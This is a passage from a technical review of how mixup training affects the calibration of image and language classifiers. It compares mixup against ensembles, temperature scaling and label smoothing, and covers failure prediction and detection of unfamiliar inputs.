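Maroñas and colleagues suggest that their results differ because their networks, such as ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121, are deeper than VGG-16 and ResNet-34. Depth alone is an unconvincing explanation. Deeper networks tend to be more overconfident, so mixup should have more overconfidence to correct, and it did improve the calibration of the 101-layer ResNeXt on ImageNet. In Maroñas and colleagues' own CIFAR-100 experiments without dropout, mixup improved the calibration of every network except a ResNet-18, one of the shallower ones.

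The mixing strength explains much of the disagreement. Maroñas and colleagues used α = 1 for the CIFAR datasets, following the original mixup paper. Thulasidasan and colleagues also found worse calibration on CIFAR-10 at that strength, and got their favorable results with weaker mixing.

The two groups still disagree about CIFAR-100, where α = 1 raised the ECE in one study and lowered it in the other. The difference here is in how overconfident the networks were to begin with. Suppose that Thulasidasan and colleagues' ResNet-18 went from being overconfident by 4.9 percentage points to being underconfident by 9.1, a shift of 14 points. Maroñas and colleagues' networks started with an average ECE of 11.6%. If that was all overconfidence, the same shift would leave them underconfident by 2.4 points, close to the measured ECE of 3.7%. The same reduction in confidence can thus nearly double one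 network's ECE and cut another's by two thirds. This calculation is rough, and the corresponding shifts on CIFAR-10 agree less well, at about 12 and 8 points.

Maroñas and colleagues offer another explanation for the CIFAR-100 result, which is that the dataset's classes may happen to blend into each other linearly, as mixup assumes. They did not test this, and the initial overconfidence explains the result without it.

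On SVHN, Birds and Cars, the networks had an ECE of only about 2% without mixup, so there was little overconfidence to remove. For datasets outside the original mixup paper, Maroñas and colleagues chose α by searching on held-out images. They can't have been searching for low calibration error, because mixup with α close to 0 is almost the same as ordinary training and would have kept the ECE near 2%.

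The sizes of a network and its dataset therefore matter mainly because they affect how overconfident the network becomes under ordinary training. A practitioner can measure this overconfidence on held-out images before deciding whether to use mixup and how strong to make it.

### Why averaging several networks lowers confidence

An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks. This usually raises accuracy and often improves calibration when the individual networks are overconfident. Combining an ensemble with mixup can make predictions underconfident, because both methods reduce confidence relative to accuracy.

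Suppose that two networks give a photograph a probability of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", while a third gives 0.2 for "cat" and 0.8 for "dog". Each network has a confidence of 0.8. The ensemble predicts "cat" with a probability of (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6. In general, for K networks,

$$\max_c \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p^{(i)}_c \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \max_c p^{(i)}_c,$$

so the ensemble's confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members. The two are equal only when there is a class that every member ranks first. If the members are neither overconfident nor underconfident on average and the ensemble is more accurate than they are, it must be underconfident by at least the gain in accuracy. If the members are already underconfident, the ensemble is even more so.

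Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derive an exact formula for two classes. Let $Y$ be 1 if the input belongs to the first class and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the predicted probability of that class. They define

$$\text{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\bigr].$$

The first term is the squared error that actually occurs, and the second is the squared error that would be expected if $p$ were correct. The difference is zero for a calibrated classifier, positive for one that is generally overconfident and negative for one that is generally underconfident. For the average $\bar p$ of K networks,

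$$\text{DC}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}\text{DC}\bigl(p^{(i)}\bigr) - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(p^{(i)}-p^{(j)}\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The last sum is positive unless all networks give the same probabilities. It grows as the networks disagree more, so the diversity that makes an ensemble more accurate also makes it less confident.

### Mixup ensembles in practice

Rahaman and Thiery worked mostly with small training sets, where ordinary networks are very overconfident. With 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a single ResNet-18 had an ECE of 20.7% without mixup and 7.0% with it. Averaging 30 mixup networks then raised the ECE to 13.9%. Most of the increase came from the first few members, since an ensemble of four already had an ECE of 12.4%. Ensembles of mixup networks were worse calibrated than single ones on every dataset they report:

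| Dataset and number of labelled images | Accuracy, single → ensemble | ECE, single → ensemble | NLL, single → ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 66.5% → 70.7% | 7.3% → 13.9% | 1.04 → 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 | 46.8% → 55.3% | 5.4% → 17.8% | 2.18 → 1.91 |
| Diabetic retinopathy (eye scans), 5,000 | 61.3% → 64.4% | 3.0% → 4.9% | 0.66 → 0.64 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes), 1,000 | 78.7% → 80.9% | 14.5% → 18.2% | 0.80 → 0.75 |
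| MNIST, 500 | 89.3% → 90.5% | 6.4% → 8.4% | 0.38 → 0.35 |

The NLL improved in every case, so by this measure the ensembles gave better probabilities overall. Their excess uncertainty is also fairly easy to correct by fitting one temperature after averaging.

Ensembling mixup models can also worsen calibration on larger datasets. Rahaman and Thiery tested Monte Carlo dropout on the full CIFAR-100 training set. This method makes an ensemble from one network by switching off different random parts of it for each prediction. Single mixup models had an ECE of 4.9%, and averaging their predictions raised it to 9.1%.

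Wen and colleagues found the same with three kinds of ensemble: Monte Carlo dropout; deep ensembles, whose members train separately; and BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights. They used a wide ResNet on the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The table shows the ECE of two kinds, each with four members, and includes a remedy that Wen and colleagues call class-adjusted mixup:

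| Ensemble | Dataset | No mixup | Mixup | Class-adjusted mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | CIFAR-10 | 1.8% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| BatchEnsemble | CIFAR-100 | 2.8% | 9.7% | 2.3% |
| BatchEnsemble | ImageNet | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Deep ensemble | CIFAR-10 | 0.78% | 6.15% | 1.92% |
| Deep ensemble | CIFAR-100 | 2.1% | 9.42% | 5.22% |

Mixup raised accuracy in every row, for instance from 81.9% to 83.1% for BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-100. It more than tripled the ECE on both CIFAR datasets but barely raised it on ImageNet.

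Ensembling causes only part of this damage. Wen and colleagues used α = 1 on the CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-100, a single wide ResNet that they trained with mixup was already underconfident, and the BatchEnsemble was more so. They don't report results for ensembles trained with weaker mixing.

They explain the clash by distinguishing uncertainty that comes from the data, such as when a photograph is unclear, from uncertainty about which model is right. A single network's predictions don't reflect the second kind, and soft labels partly make up for this by lowering its confidence in general. An ensemble's predictions already reflect it through the disagreement between members, so softening the labels as well counts it twice. Consistent with this, label smoothing also worsened the calibration of their ensembles on CIFAR-10, especially with ε of 0.2 or more.

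Results with AugMix, which blends altered copies of a single image and keeps its label, only partly support the account. AugMix lowered the deep ensemble's ECE from 0.78% to 0.59% on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 2.1% to 5.13% on CIFAR-100. An ensemble's calibration can therefore worsen even without softened labels.

### Mixing only the overconfident classes

Class-adjusted mixup relies on some classes being harder than others. After each epoch, Wen and colleagues measure each class's accuracy and average confidence on held-out images. In the next epoch, they apply mixup only to classes where accuracy doesn't exceed confidence. On CIFAR-10, the rule applied mixup to cats and dogs in more than 80% of epochs and to cars and ships in fewer than 10%.

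The remedy kept most of the gain in accuracy, losing at most about 0.2 percentage points compared with full mixup. It also gave BatchEnsemble better calibration than training without mixup. It only partly restored the calibration of deep ensembles, whose ECE remained more than twice as high as without mixup. Wen and colleagues leave this as an open problem. The rule also needs held-out images for every class, and it treats all images in a class alike, even though a class of mostly clear photographs may contain a few ambiguous ones.

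### Weak mixup as a baseline in 2026

Xie and colleagues tested plain mixup at α = 0.2 as a baseline for their own calibration method. Mixup lowered the average ECE of both ResNets and both Llama models on all three datasets used for each type of model. The ECE of a ResNet-50 fell from 3.4% to 1.7% on CIFAR-10, from 9.2% to 5.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 5.5% to 3.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The ECE of a ResNet-101 fell by similar or larger amounts.

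The language models answered multiple-choice questions, with the answer letters as classes. All of them were overconfident after ordinary fine-tuning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, mixup lowered the ECE of Llama3-8B from 17.2% to 10.5% and that of Llama3.1-8B from 17.4% to 12.8%. Accuracy also fell, from 81.3% to 79.6% for Llama3-8B and from 81.5% to 80.2% for Llama3.1-8B. On two easier sets of science questions, mixup lowered the ECE of Llama3-8B by less than one percentage point.

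These results fit the earlier ones, since the mixing was weak and the models were overconfident without it. They also show that weak mixing can correct too little of that overconfidence. Xie and colleagues' own method reached an ECE of 1.3% with the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.4% for mixup. Their method reached 3.6% with Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge.

### Strong mixup in a network that can stop early

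*ADC-RANet* (Severino de Araujo, Hollard and colleagues, 2026) uses mixup in a network whose confidence determines how much computation it uses. The network, RANet, first processes an image at low resolution and stops if the first of its eight classifiers is confident enough. Otherwise, it passes the image to later classifiers, which use higher resolutions. An overconfident early classifier therefore causes mistakes that a later one might have avoided.

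When RANet was trained on CIFAR-100 with strong mixing (α = 2), mixup reduced the gap, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, from 0.07 to 0.01 at the first classifier and from 0.29–0.48 to 0.10–0.22 at the later ones. Temperature scaling on the network without mixup helped less, leaving gaps of 0.07 at the first classifier and 0.25–0.40 at the others. The gaps reported for each classifier must cover only the images that stop there, because some of them would be impossible over the whole test set.

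The later classifiers are overconfident after mixing at α = 2, although underconfidence was found elsewhere, because they receive only images that the earlier ones could not settle. These images are harder than average, so confidence that suits the whole test set is too high for them.

Severino de Araujo and colleagues also set the confidence threshold for stopping to 80%. Mixup then reduced the share of images that stopped at the first classifier from 58% to 41%, and raised accuracy on those images from 87.7% to 95.1%. Most of this rise comes from stricter selection, since the first classifier's accuracy on the full test set improved only from 67.4% to 68.4%. The share of images that reached the last classifier grew from 5% to 25%.

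Adding up the figures for all eight classifiers gives an overall accuracy of about 73.7% without mixup and 76.5% with it. The network tends to stop later with mixup, which raises average computation per image from about 32 million to 48 million operations. The last classifier's accuracy on the full test set also rose, from 74.3% to 76.3%, so part of the overall gain comes from better classifiers rather than better stopping decisions. A higher stopping threshold would also have made the ordinary network stop later, so a comparison at a single threshold can't show how much of the benefit requires mixup.

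## Calibration after temperature scaling, and the ranking of errors

A network's expected calibration error (ECE) straight after training depends heavily on how confident the training method has made it. Fitting a single temperature can correct that confidence with very little computation. In *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore fitted a separate temperature to each network before comparing them.

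Temperature scaling can reverse mixup's calibration advantage. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-110 had an ECE of 11.9% after ordinary training and 3.9% after mixup with α = 0.5. Temperature scaling reduced these to 2.6% and 3.2% respectively. In this comparison, the mixup network is therefore better calibrated only when no labelled images can be held out to fit the temperature.

### Mixup and ordinary training with fitted temperatures

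Wang and colleagues trained ResNets with 18, 50, 110 and 152 layers on four datasets, at three mixing strengths. That gives 48 comparisons with ordinary training, each averaged over three runs. Averaging over the four networks as well gives the following ECEs before and after temperature scaling:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Mixup, α = 0.1 | Mixup, α = 0.5 | Mixup, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
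| SVHN | 2.5% → 0.76% | 2.4% → 1.04% | 9.5% → 1.23% | 13.8% → 1.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6% → 0.73% | 2.5% → 1.08% | 6.5% → 1.08% | 11.3% → 0.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.8% → 2.51% | 5.2% → 1.67% | 5.6% → 2.41% | 8.9% → 2.61% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 21.5% → 1.31% | 9.1% → 1.56% | 3.3% → 1.53% | 6.3% → 1.85% |

Before temperature scaling, mixup had the lower ECE in 29 of the 48 comparisons. Afterwards it had the lower ECE in only seven, tied in two and had the higher ECE in 39. Six of the seven were on CIFAR-100, with all four networks at α = 0.1, where the gain was substantial, and with the ResNet-18 at the two larger strengths. The seventh was on Tiny-ImageNet, where the difference was 0.01 percentage points.

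Badly chosen temperatures don't explain why mixup had worse calibration after temperature scaling. Wang and colleagues also picked the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test images, which no practitioner could do, and mixup was still worse in 40 of the 48 comparisons. Mixup also did worse with larger networks. After ordinary temperature scaling, five of the seven comparisons it won used ResNet-18 or ResNet-50.

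The harm is consistent but small. After temperature scaling, mixup's ECE was never more than 1.1 percentage points above that of ordinary training, whereas before scaling the two differed by up to 19.2 points. On CIFAR-100 at α = 1, mixup raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 78.5% and the recalibrated ECE by only 0.1 points, a tradeoff many users would accept. But these experiments undermine the case for using mixup as a calibration method when users can fit a temperature.

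### Softened labels or mixed images

Mixup changes both the images and the labels, and either could be responsible. To separate them, Wang and colleagues trained four variants based on Carratino and colleagues' decomposition of mixup into shrinkage towards the mean and random noise. Two variants soften the labels and two keep them one-hot. The ECEs below are after temperature scaling, averaged over the same four ResNets:

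| Training images | Labels | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 | ECE, Tiny-ImageNet | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One-hot (ordinary training) | 0.73% | 2.51% | 1.31% | 74.9% |
| Mixed | Mixed (mixup, α = 1) | 0.86% | 2.61% | 1.85% | 78.5% |
| Shrunken towards the average image | Shrunken towards the average label | 1.65% | 4.75% | 2.06% | 71.0% |
| Original | Mixed with a random partner's label | 1.52% | 4.08% | 1.68% | 76.4% |
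| Mixed within a class | One-hot | 0.62% | 1.81% | 1.59% | 73.8% |
| Mixed across classes | One-hot, from the first image | 0.51% | 1.97% | 1.64% | 75.1% |

After temperature scaling, the variants with softened labels were much worse calibrated than ordinary training on both CIFAR datasets, and those with one-hot labels were slightly better. The pattern was the same on SVHN. Wang and colleagues conclude that softened labels worsen calibration by penalizing confidence during training, which leaves less for temperature scaling to improve.

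The evidence is weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, where mixing the images raised the ECE even with one-hot labels. Full mixup also did far better on CIFAR than either variant with softened labels. The harm seems greatest when an image with a soft label shows no sign of mixing. When the image is a real blend, the split label matches its visible content, so the network can learn to be less confident about blends in particular.

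The one-hot variants don't solve the problem on their own, because they lose most of mixup's gain in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, mixing images without mixing their labels gave 75.1% accuracy, hardly better than ordinary training.

*Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) interprets its results as a sign that mixup reduces overconfidence not only by softening labels but also in some other way. The paper trains a small network, MobileNetV2, to imitate the soft outputs of a larger one on CIFAR-100. Adding mixup lowered the ECE however soft those outputs were. But the ECE would also be expected to fall if mixup simply lowered confidence further, so deciding between the two explanations would require a comparison with fitted temperatures.

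### Recovering each example's own output

Wang and colleagues wanted to keep the mixed images and still train on one-hot labels. Their remedy, mixup inference in training, works as follows.

1. Take two training images $x_a$ and $x_b$ and mix them twice, with different weights. With weights of 0.8 and 0.3, the mixtures are $0.8x_a + 0.2x_b$ and $0.3x_a + 0.7x_b$.
2. Run both mixtures through the network to get two sets of logits, $f_1$ and $f_2$.
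3. Assume that the logits mix in the same proportions as the images. If $a$ and $b$ are the logits that belong to the two original images, then

$$f_1 = 0.8a + 0.2b, \qquad f_2 = 0.3a + 0.7b.$$

4. Solve these two equations for $a$ and $b$:

$$a = 1.4f_1 - 0.4f_2, \qquad b = 1.6f_2 - 0.6f_1.$$

5. Apply the softmax to $a$ and $b$, and compute the usual cross-entropy against the one-hot labels of $x_a$ and $x_b$.

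Suppose $x_a$ is a cat and $x_b$ a dog, and the "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit is 3 on the first mixture and −2 on the second. The recovered differences are 1.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 5 for the cat and −1.6 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −5 for the dog. With two classes, the network's confidence would be 0.95 and 0.88 on the mixtures but 0.993 on each recovered image. The network can therefore fit one-hot labels and still be less confident on mixtures.

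For weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the general solution is

$$a = \frac{(1-\lambda_2)f_1 - (1-\lambda_1)f_2}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}, \qquad b = \frac{\lambda_1 f_2 - \lambda_2 f_1}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}.$$

When the two weights are close together, the division turns small errors in the network's outputs into large ones. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, for example, $a$ would be $5.5f_1 - 4.5f_2$. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested a version that forces the weights to differ by more than one half.

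The assumption in step 3 is only approximately true of a deep network. The fullest version of the method applies the same idea inside the network as well. After each block of layers it recovers the features of the two images, mixes them again with new weights and passes them on. With the weights forced apart, this version gave the following averages over the four ResNets, where each ECE is again after temperature scaling:

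| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: mixup | Accuracy: remedy | ECE: ordinary | ECE: mixup | ECE: remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.9% | 95.5% | 96.3% | 0.76% | 1.12% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 96.2% | 96.1% | 0.73% | 0.86% | 0.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.9% | 78.5% | 78.3% | 2.51% | 2.61% | 1.97% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.8% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 1.31% | 1.85% | 1.37% |

On every dataset, the remedy's accuracy was higher than mixup's or within 0.2 points of it, and its ECE was lower. Compared with ordinary training, the remedy clearly improved calibration only on CIFAR-100, and on the other datasets the ECE differed by about 0.1 points or less. Removing the forced gap between the weights lowered the ECE slightly further but reduced accuracy on all four datasets. Recovering the outputs only at the last layer worked less well, and on SVHN it reduced accuracy to 94.4%, below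 that of ordinary training.

Wang and colleagues also tried recovering outputs at test time from a network trained with plain mixup. They mixed each test image with other images 15 times and averaged the recovered predictions. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, this cut the recalibrated ECE from 3.0% to 1.4% and raised accuracy from 79.3% to 79.9%. But the method needs many passes through the network for each image, and with the same amount of computation it was no better than averaging several independently trained networks.

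### When one temperature cannot be enough

Chidambaram and Ge (2023) argue the opposite in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*. They prove that when classes overlap, temperature scaling can fail where a form of mixup succeeds.

In the simplest example, $k$ classes come in pairs. The inputs of each class are spread evenly over an interval of length 1 on a line. The two intervals in a pair overlap, and different pairs lie far apart. An input in an overlap is equally likely to belong to either class of the pair.

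The theorem makes two assumptions about the ordinary network. First, the network fits every training example, giving the labelled class a logit that exceeds all others by more than $\log k$ and keeping the other logits within a constant of each other. Second, its logits change little very close to many of the training examples. A new input in the overlap of classes A and B that lies next to a training example of A therefore gets a confident prediction of A, although B is just as likely.

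A single temperature can lower this confidence but can't move the probability specifically to the other plausible class. Suppose there are 100 classes, the true probabilities are 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, and the network gives A a high logit and the other 99 classes equal, lower ones. B then gets the same probability as the 98 irrelevant classes at every temperature. The best temperature gives 0.5 to A and about 0.005 to B. Chidambaram and Ge measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected log loss in excess of what the true probabilities would incur. At the best temperature it is ½ log 99, or about 2.3, compared with 3.9 for giving all 100 classes the same probability.

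By the theorem, this error grows at least in proportion to $\log k$ times the amount of overlap. The error of uniform guessing grows at the same rate, so for many classes the scaled network is in this sense no better than random. The result holds even if someone who knows the true probabilities chooses the temperature. It extends to inputs with any number of dimensions if the classes are roughly equally common, each class overlaps with at most a fixed number of others, and the inputs are spread fairly evenly within each overlap.

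Mixup avoids the problem because blends of A and B examples fill the overlap and carry both labels. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the error then stays below a constant, regardless of how many classes there are or how much they overlap. Their version of mixup blends $d+1$ nearby examples at a time instead of the standard two, because lines between pairs of examples have no volume in a space of $d$ dimensions. For CIFAR, that would mean blending 3,073 images at a time. They conjecture that two are enough for real networks, which behave more regularly than the proof assumes.

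The theorem doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' results. It concerns the probabilities of all the classes, while the usual ECE uses only the highest one. In the example with 100 classes, the scaled network predicts A with a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time, so its ECE in that region is zero. The proof also requires the network to have memorized contradictory labels in the overlap, which may not happen if training stops earlier.

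#### Experiments with overlapping classes

Chidambaram and Ge first tested the idea on two Gaussian classes in 300 dimensions, using a ResNeXt-50 and 4,000 training examples. Moving the class means closer together increased the overlap. They compared ordinary training plus temperature scaling with mixup that had no temperature scaling, and measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the ECE:

| Distance between class means | NLL: ordinary, scaled | NLL: mixup | NLL: mixtures of five | ECE: ordinary, scaled | ECE: mixup | ECE: mixtures of five |
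|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 standard deviations | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.87 | 3.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.17 | 4.30 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

When the classes overlap, the scaled network has an NLL of 3.73, so its temperature can't have been the best one. A very high temperature gives each of the two classes a probability of one half, which makes the NLL log 2, or 0.69, whatever the data. The best temperature can't do worse than that on the held-out examples, and it should do nearly as well on test examples from the same distribution. The fitted temperature therefore left the network far too confident.

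The image experiments have the same flaw. To create overlaps in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, Chidambaram and Ge paired up the classes and switched 0%, 25% or 50% of the labels within each pair. Mixup had the lower NLL in all nine cases, but in six of them the scaled network did worse than uniform guessing. On CIFAR-100 with no switched labels, the scaled network's NLL was 5.50, mixup's was 2.46, and uniform guessing would have given 4.61. Beating a badly corrected network doesn't show whether mixup beats a well-corrected one, which is the comparison that the theorem is about.

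### Setting aside the least confident predictions

Many users need confidence to decide which predictions to trust. A clinic may let a classifier handle the scans it labels with high confidence and send the rest to a doctor, which works only if wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence than right ones. A good ECE doesn't guarantee this. Researchers call the task failure prediction, or selective classification when the classifier gives no answer below a confidence threshold. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) observes that papers on calibration and papers on selective prediction usually leave out each other's measures.

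The two basic measures of a selective classifier are coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. The classifier in the earlier example makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 0.6, of which 65 are right. If it answers everything, its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 27.5%. If it answers only at 0.9, its coverage falls to 50% and its selective risk to 20%.

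The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives an equivalent form:

$$\text{AURC} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln(1-G(s))\cdot \ell\,\bigr],$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and $G(s)$ is the share of predictions with lower confidence. An error more confident than 99% of all predictions has a weight of 4.6, an error in the middle 0.69, and one at the very bottom zero. The AURC also falls when accuracy rises, so a network can improve on it without ranking its errors any better.

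Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that mixup can improve calibration while worsening the ranking of errors. On CIFAR-10, it cut the ECE of a ResNet-110 from 4.1% to 3.0%, but the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions fell from 0.908 to 0.869. Mixup also worsened the ranking for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

A later paper by largely the same group, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, gives results for three networks on two datasets. The last column gives the share of errors that still pass when the threshold lets through 95% of the right predictions:

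| Dataset and network | AUROC, ordinary → mixup | AURC, ordinary → mixup | Errors that pass, ordinary → mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.901 → 0.862 | 0.95% → 1.63% | 43.3% → 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 0.931 → 0.908 | 0.48% → 0.53% | 30.2% → 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.931 → 0.899 | 0.57% → 0.96% | 38.6% → 37.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.849 → 0.846 | 8.91% → 8.74% | 65.7% → 63.0% |
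| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 0.885 → 0.876 | 4.68% → 4.69% | 56.6% → 56.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.862 → 0.861 | 6.61% → 6.38% | 62.8% → 63.9% |

Mixup clearly worsened the ranking of errors on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC of two of the networks barely changed, and their AURC improved because mixup made them more accurate.

The last column shows that mixup let slightly fewer errors through at a lenient threshold in five of the six cases. Since the AUROC still fell, more errors must have passed at stricter thresholds. Mixup therefore does the most harm to users who accept only the most confident predictions.

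Temperature scaling causes part of this harm too, because it can change how predictions rank by confidence when there are more than two classes. For the DenseNet on CIFAR-10, fitting a temperature after ordinary training lowered the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.911, about the same as the 0.912 that Zhu and colleagues measured with mixup. The ResNet-110's AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.892, compared with 0.869 for mixup. Users of temperature scaling can avoid this loss by ranking predictions by their original confidence and reporting the scaled confidence. Mixup changes the network itself, so the ranking from ordinary training is not available.

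### How softened labels blur the ranking

Zhu and colleagues found that mixup lowers the network's confidence in its correct predictions, so the confidence levels of correct and wrong predictions overlap more. In their view, penalizing confidence on every example erases information about which examples are hard.

The expected log loss is the sum of the calibration error, the grouping loss and the randomness that no model can remove. The grouping loss arises when inputs with the same predicted probabilities have different true ones. Suppose a network gives two inputs a confidence of 0.7, but one prediction has a 95% chance of being right and the other 45%. The average is correct, so there is no calibration error, but the user can't tell from the confidence which of the two to check. Temperature scaling can't help, because it treats the two inputs alike.

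A general fall in confidence wouldn't blur the ranking if it left all predictions in the same order. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, explain how label smoothing changes the order. The gradient of the cross-entropy for each logit is the predicted probability minus the label. If $\pi_k$ is the true probability of class $k$, smoothing with strength ε adds

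$$\varepsilon\Bigl(\pi_k - \frac{1}{K}\Bigr)$$

to that gradient, and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. For the predicted class, $\pi_k$ is the chance that the prediction is right. Smoothing therefore pushes the top logit down hardest where the network is most likely to be right.

With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the extra downward push is 0.09 for a prediction that is certain to be right and 0.01 for one with a 20% chance of being right. If the two predictions start with the same confidence, the one more likely to be right ends up with lower confidence.

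Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and another network to label every pixel in street scenes. Label smoothing consistently worsened selective classification, and stronger smoothing worsened it more. When they allowed an error rate of only 1% on ImageNet, the networks trained with smoothing had to abstain on almost every image. But at high coverage, smoothing slightly lowered the error rate, much as mixup did at Zhu and colleagues' lenient threshold.

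Xia and colleagues largely undid the harm without retraining by dividing the logits by their norm and using the largest result as the score. For the same softmax confidence, smoothed networks tend to have larger top logits when they are wrong, so the division lowers the scores of those predictions. The division made little difference to networks trained on one-hot labels.

They deliberately left mixup out of these experiments and named its effect on selective classification as a question for future work. Their argument should apply in part to mixup, because its labels also move towards the average label. But mixup softens a label only when it also blends the image, and the results suggest this limits the harm. In all six of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons, label smoothing lowered the AUROC more than mixup did. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, it fell to 0.814 with smoothing and 0.862 with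 mixup. Similarly, among Wang and colleagues' variants on CIFAR, softening labels alone harmed calibration more than mixing the images as well.

Calibration and ranking can improve together. Zhu and colleagues combined two methods that look for flat minima, where small changes to the network's weights hardly affect the loss. One method averages the weights from many points in training, and the other minimizes the loss at the worst nearby weights. Together they raised the ResNet-110's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.908 to 0.938 and cut its ECE from 4.1% to 0.5%, without softening any labels. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.872 and the ECE fell from 15.7% to 3.4%.

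## Shifted and unfamiliar inputs

Most of the measurements so far used test images from the same source as the training images. For an animal classifier, a blurred photograph of a dog is an example of distribution shift, and the classifier should still recognize the dog. A photograph of a shoe is an out-of-distribution input, and the classifier should give any prediction for it low confidence.

Mixup doesn't obviously teach a network to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Every mixture lies in the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of training examples, and the loss doesn't depend on the network's output anywhere else. Suppose class A has one example at position 0 on a line and class B has one at position 1. A network whose logit for B is $4(x - \tfrac12)$ fits the mixed labels to within 0.12 everywhere between the two examples. At position 3,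 far from both, its logit is 10, and it predicts B with a confidence of 0.99995. Another network could match this one between 0 and 1 but return to a probability of one half further out, and it would have exactly the same mixup loss.

A familiar input can lie outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. A new photograph of a cat, for example, is rarely an exact weighted average of training photographs. Whether mixup helps with unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on how networks extrapolate, which has to be determined by experiment.

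### Unseen classes and random noise

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They then measured how well its confidence separated STL-10 images from two kinds of unfamiliar input, photographs of ImageNet classes that it had never seen and Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the training images:

| Method | AUROC, unseen ImageNet classes | AUROC, Gaussian noise |
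|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.806 | 0.733 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 | 0.833 | 0.959 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | 0.789 | 0.706 |
| Ordinary training, temperature scaling | 0.562 | 0.542 |

They also moved each image $x$ out of the convex hull by testing the networks on $x + \mu\hat{d}$, where $\hat{d}$ is a random direction, for increasing distances μ. The ordinary network's confidence fell at first but soon rose again as the images became noisier. The mixup network's confidence and accuracy both fell gradually. At μ = 100, the mixup network still classified about 25% of the images correctly, while the ordinary network was at the chance level of 10%.

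This evidence is narrow. A step in a random direction adds noise to every pixel, so the hull test and the Gaussian images measure much the same ability. A classifier in use is more likely to be given photographs of things it wasn't trained on, and the AUROC for those rose by only 0.027. All these experiments used the same architecture and training set, a limit that Thulasidasan and colleagues acknowledge.

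### The odd result for temperature scaling

The last row of the table suggests that temperature scaling almost destroys a network's ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. Thulasidasan and colleagues say this happens because scaling lowers confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. That can't fully explain the result, because confidence can fall on all inputs without changing how they rank by confidence, and so without changing the AUROC.

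Temperature scaling can change the order of inputs by confidence, though, when there are more than two classes. Suppose a network with ten classes gives one input a logit of 4 and nine logits of 0, and gives a second input logits of 4 and 2.5 and eight logits of −6. The confidences are 0.86 and 0.82, so the first input looks more familiar. At a temperature of 2 they become 0.45 and 0.66, and the second looks more familiar. The first input's confidence falls further because all nine other classes gain probability, while the second input has only one other class with a substantial probability.

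In practice, such reordering seems to matter little for detection. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, compared plain confidence with temperature-scaled confidence on networks trained on each of four datasets. Scaling slightly raised the AUROC in all eight comparisons, for example from 0.8803 to 0.8809 for a CIFAR-10 network and from 0.760 to 0.771 for an ImageNet network on the harder unfamiliar images.

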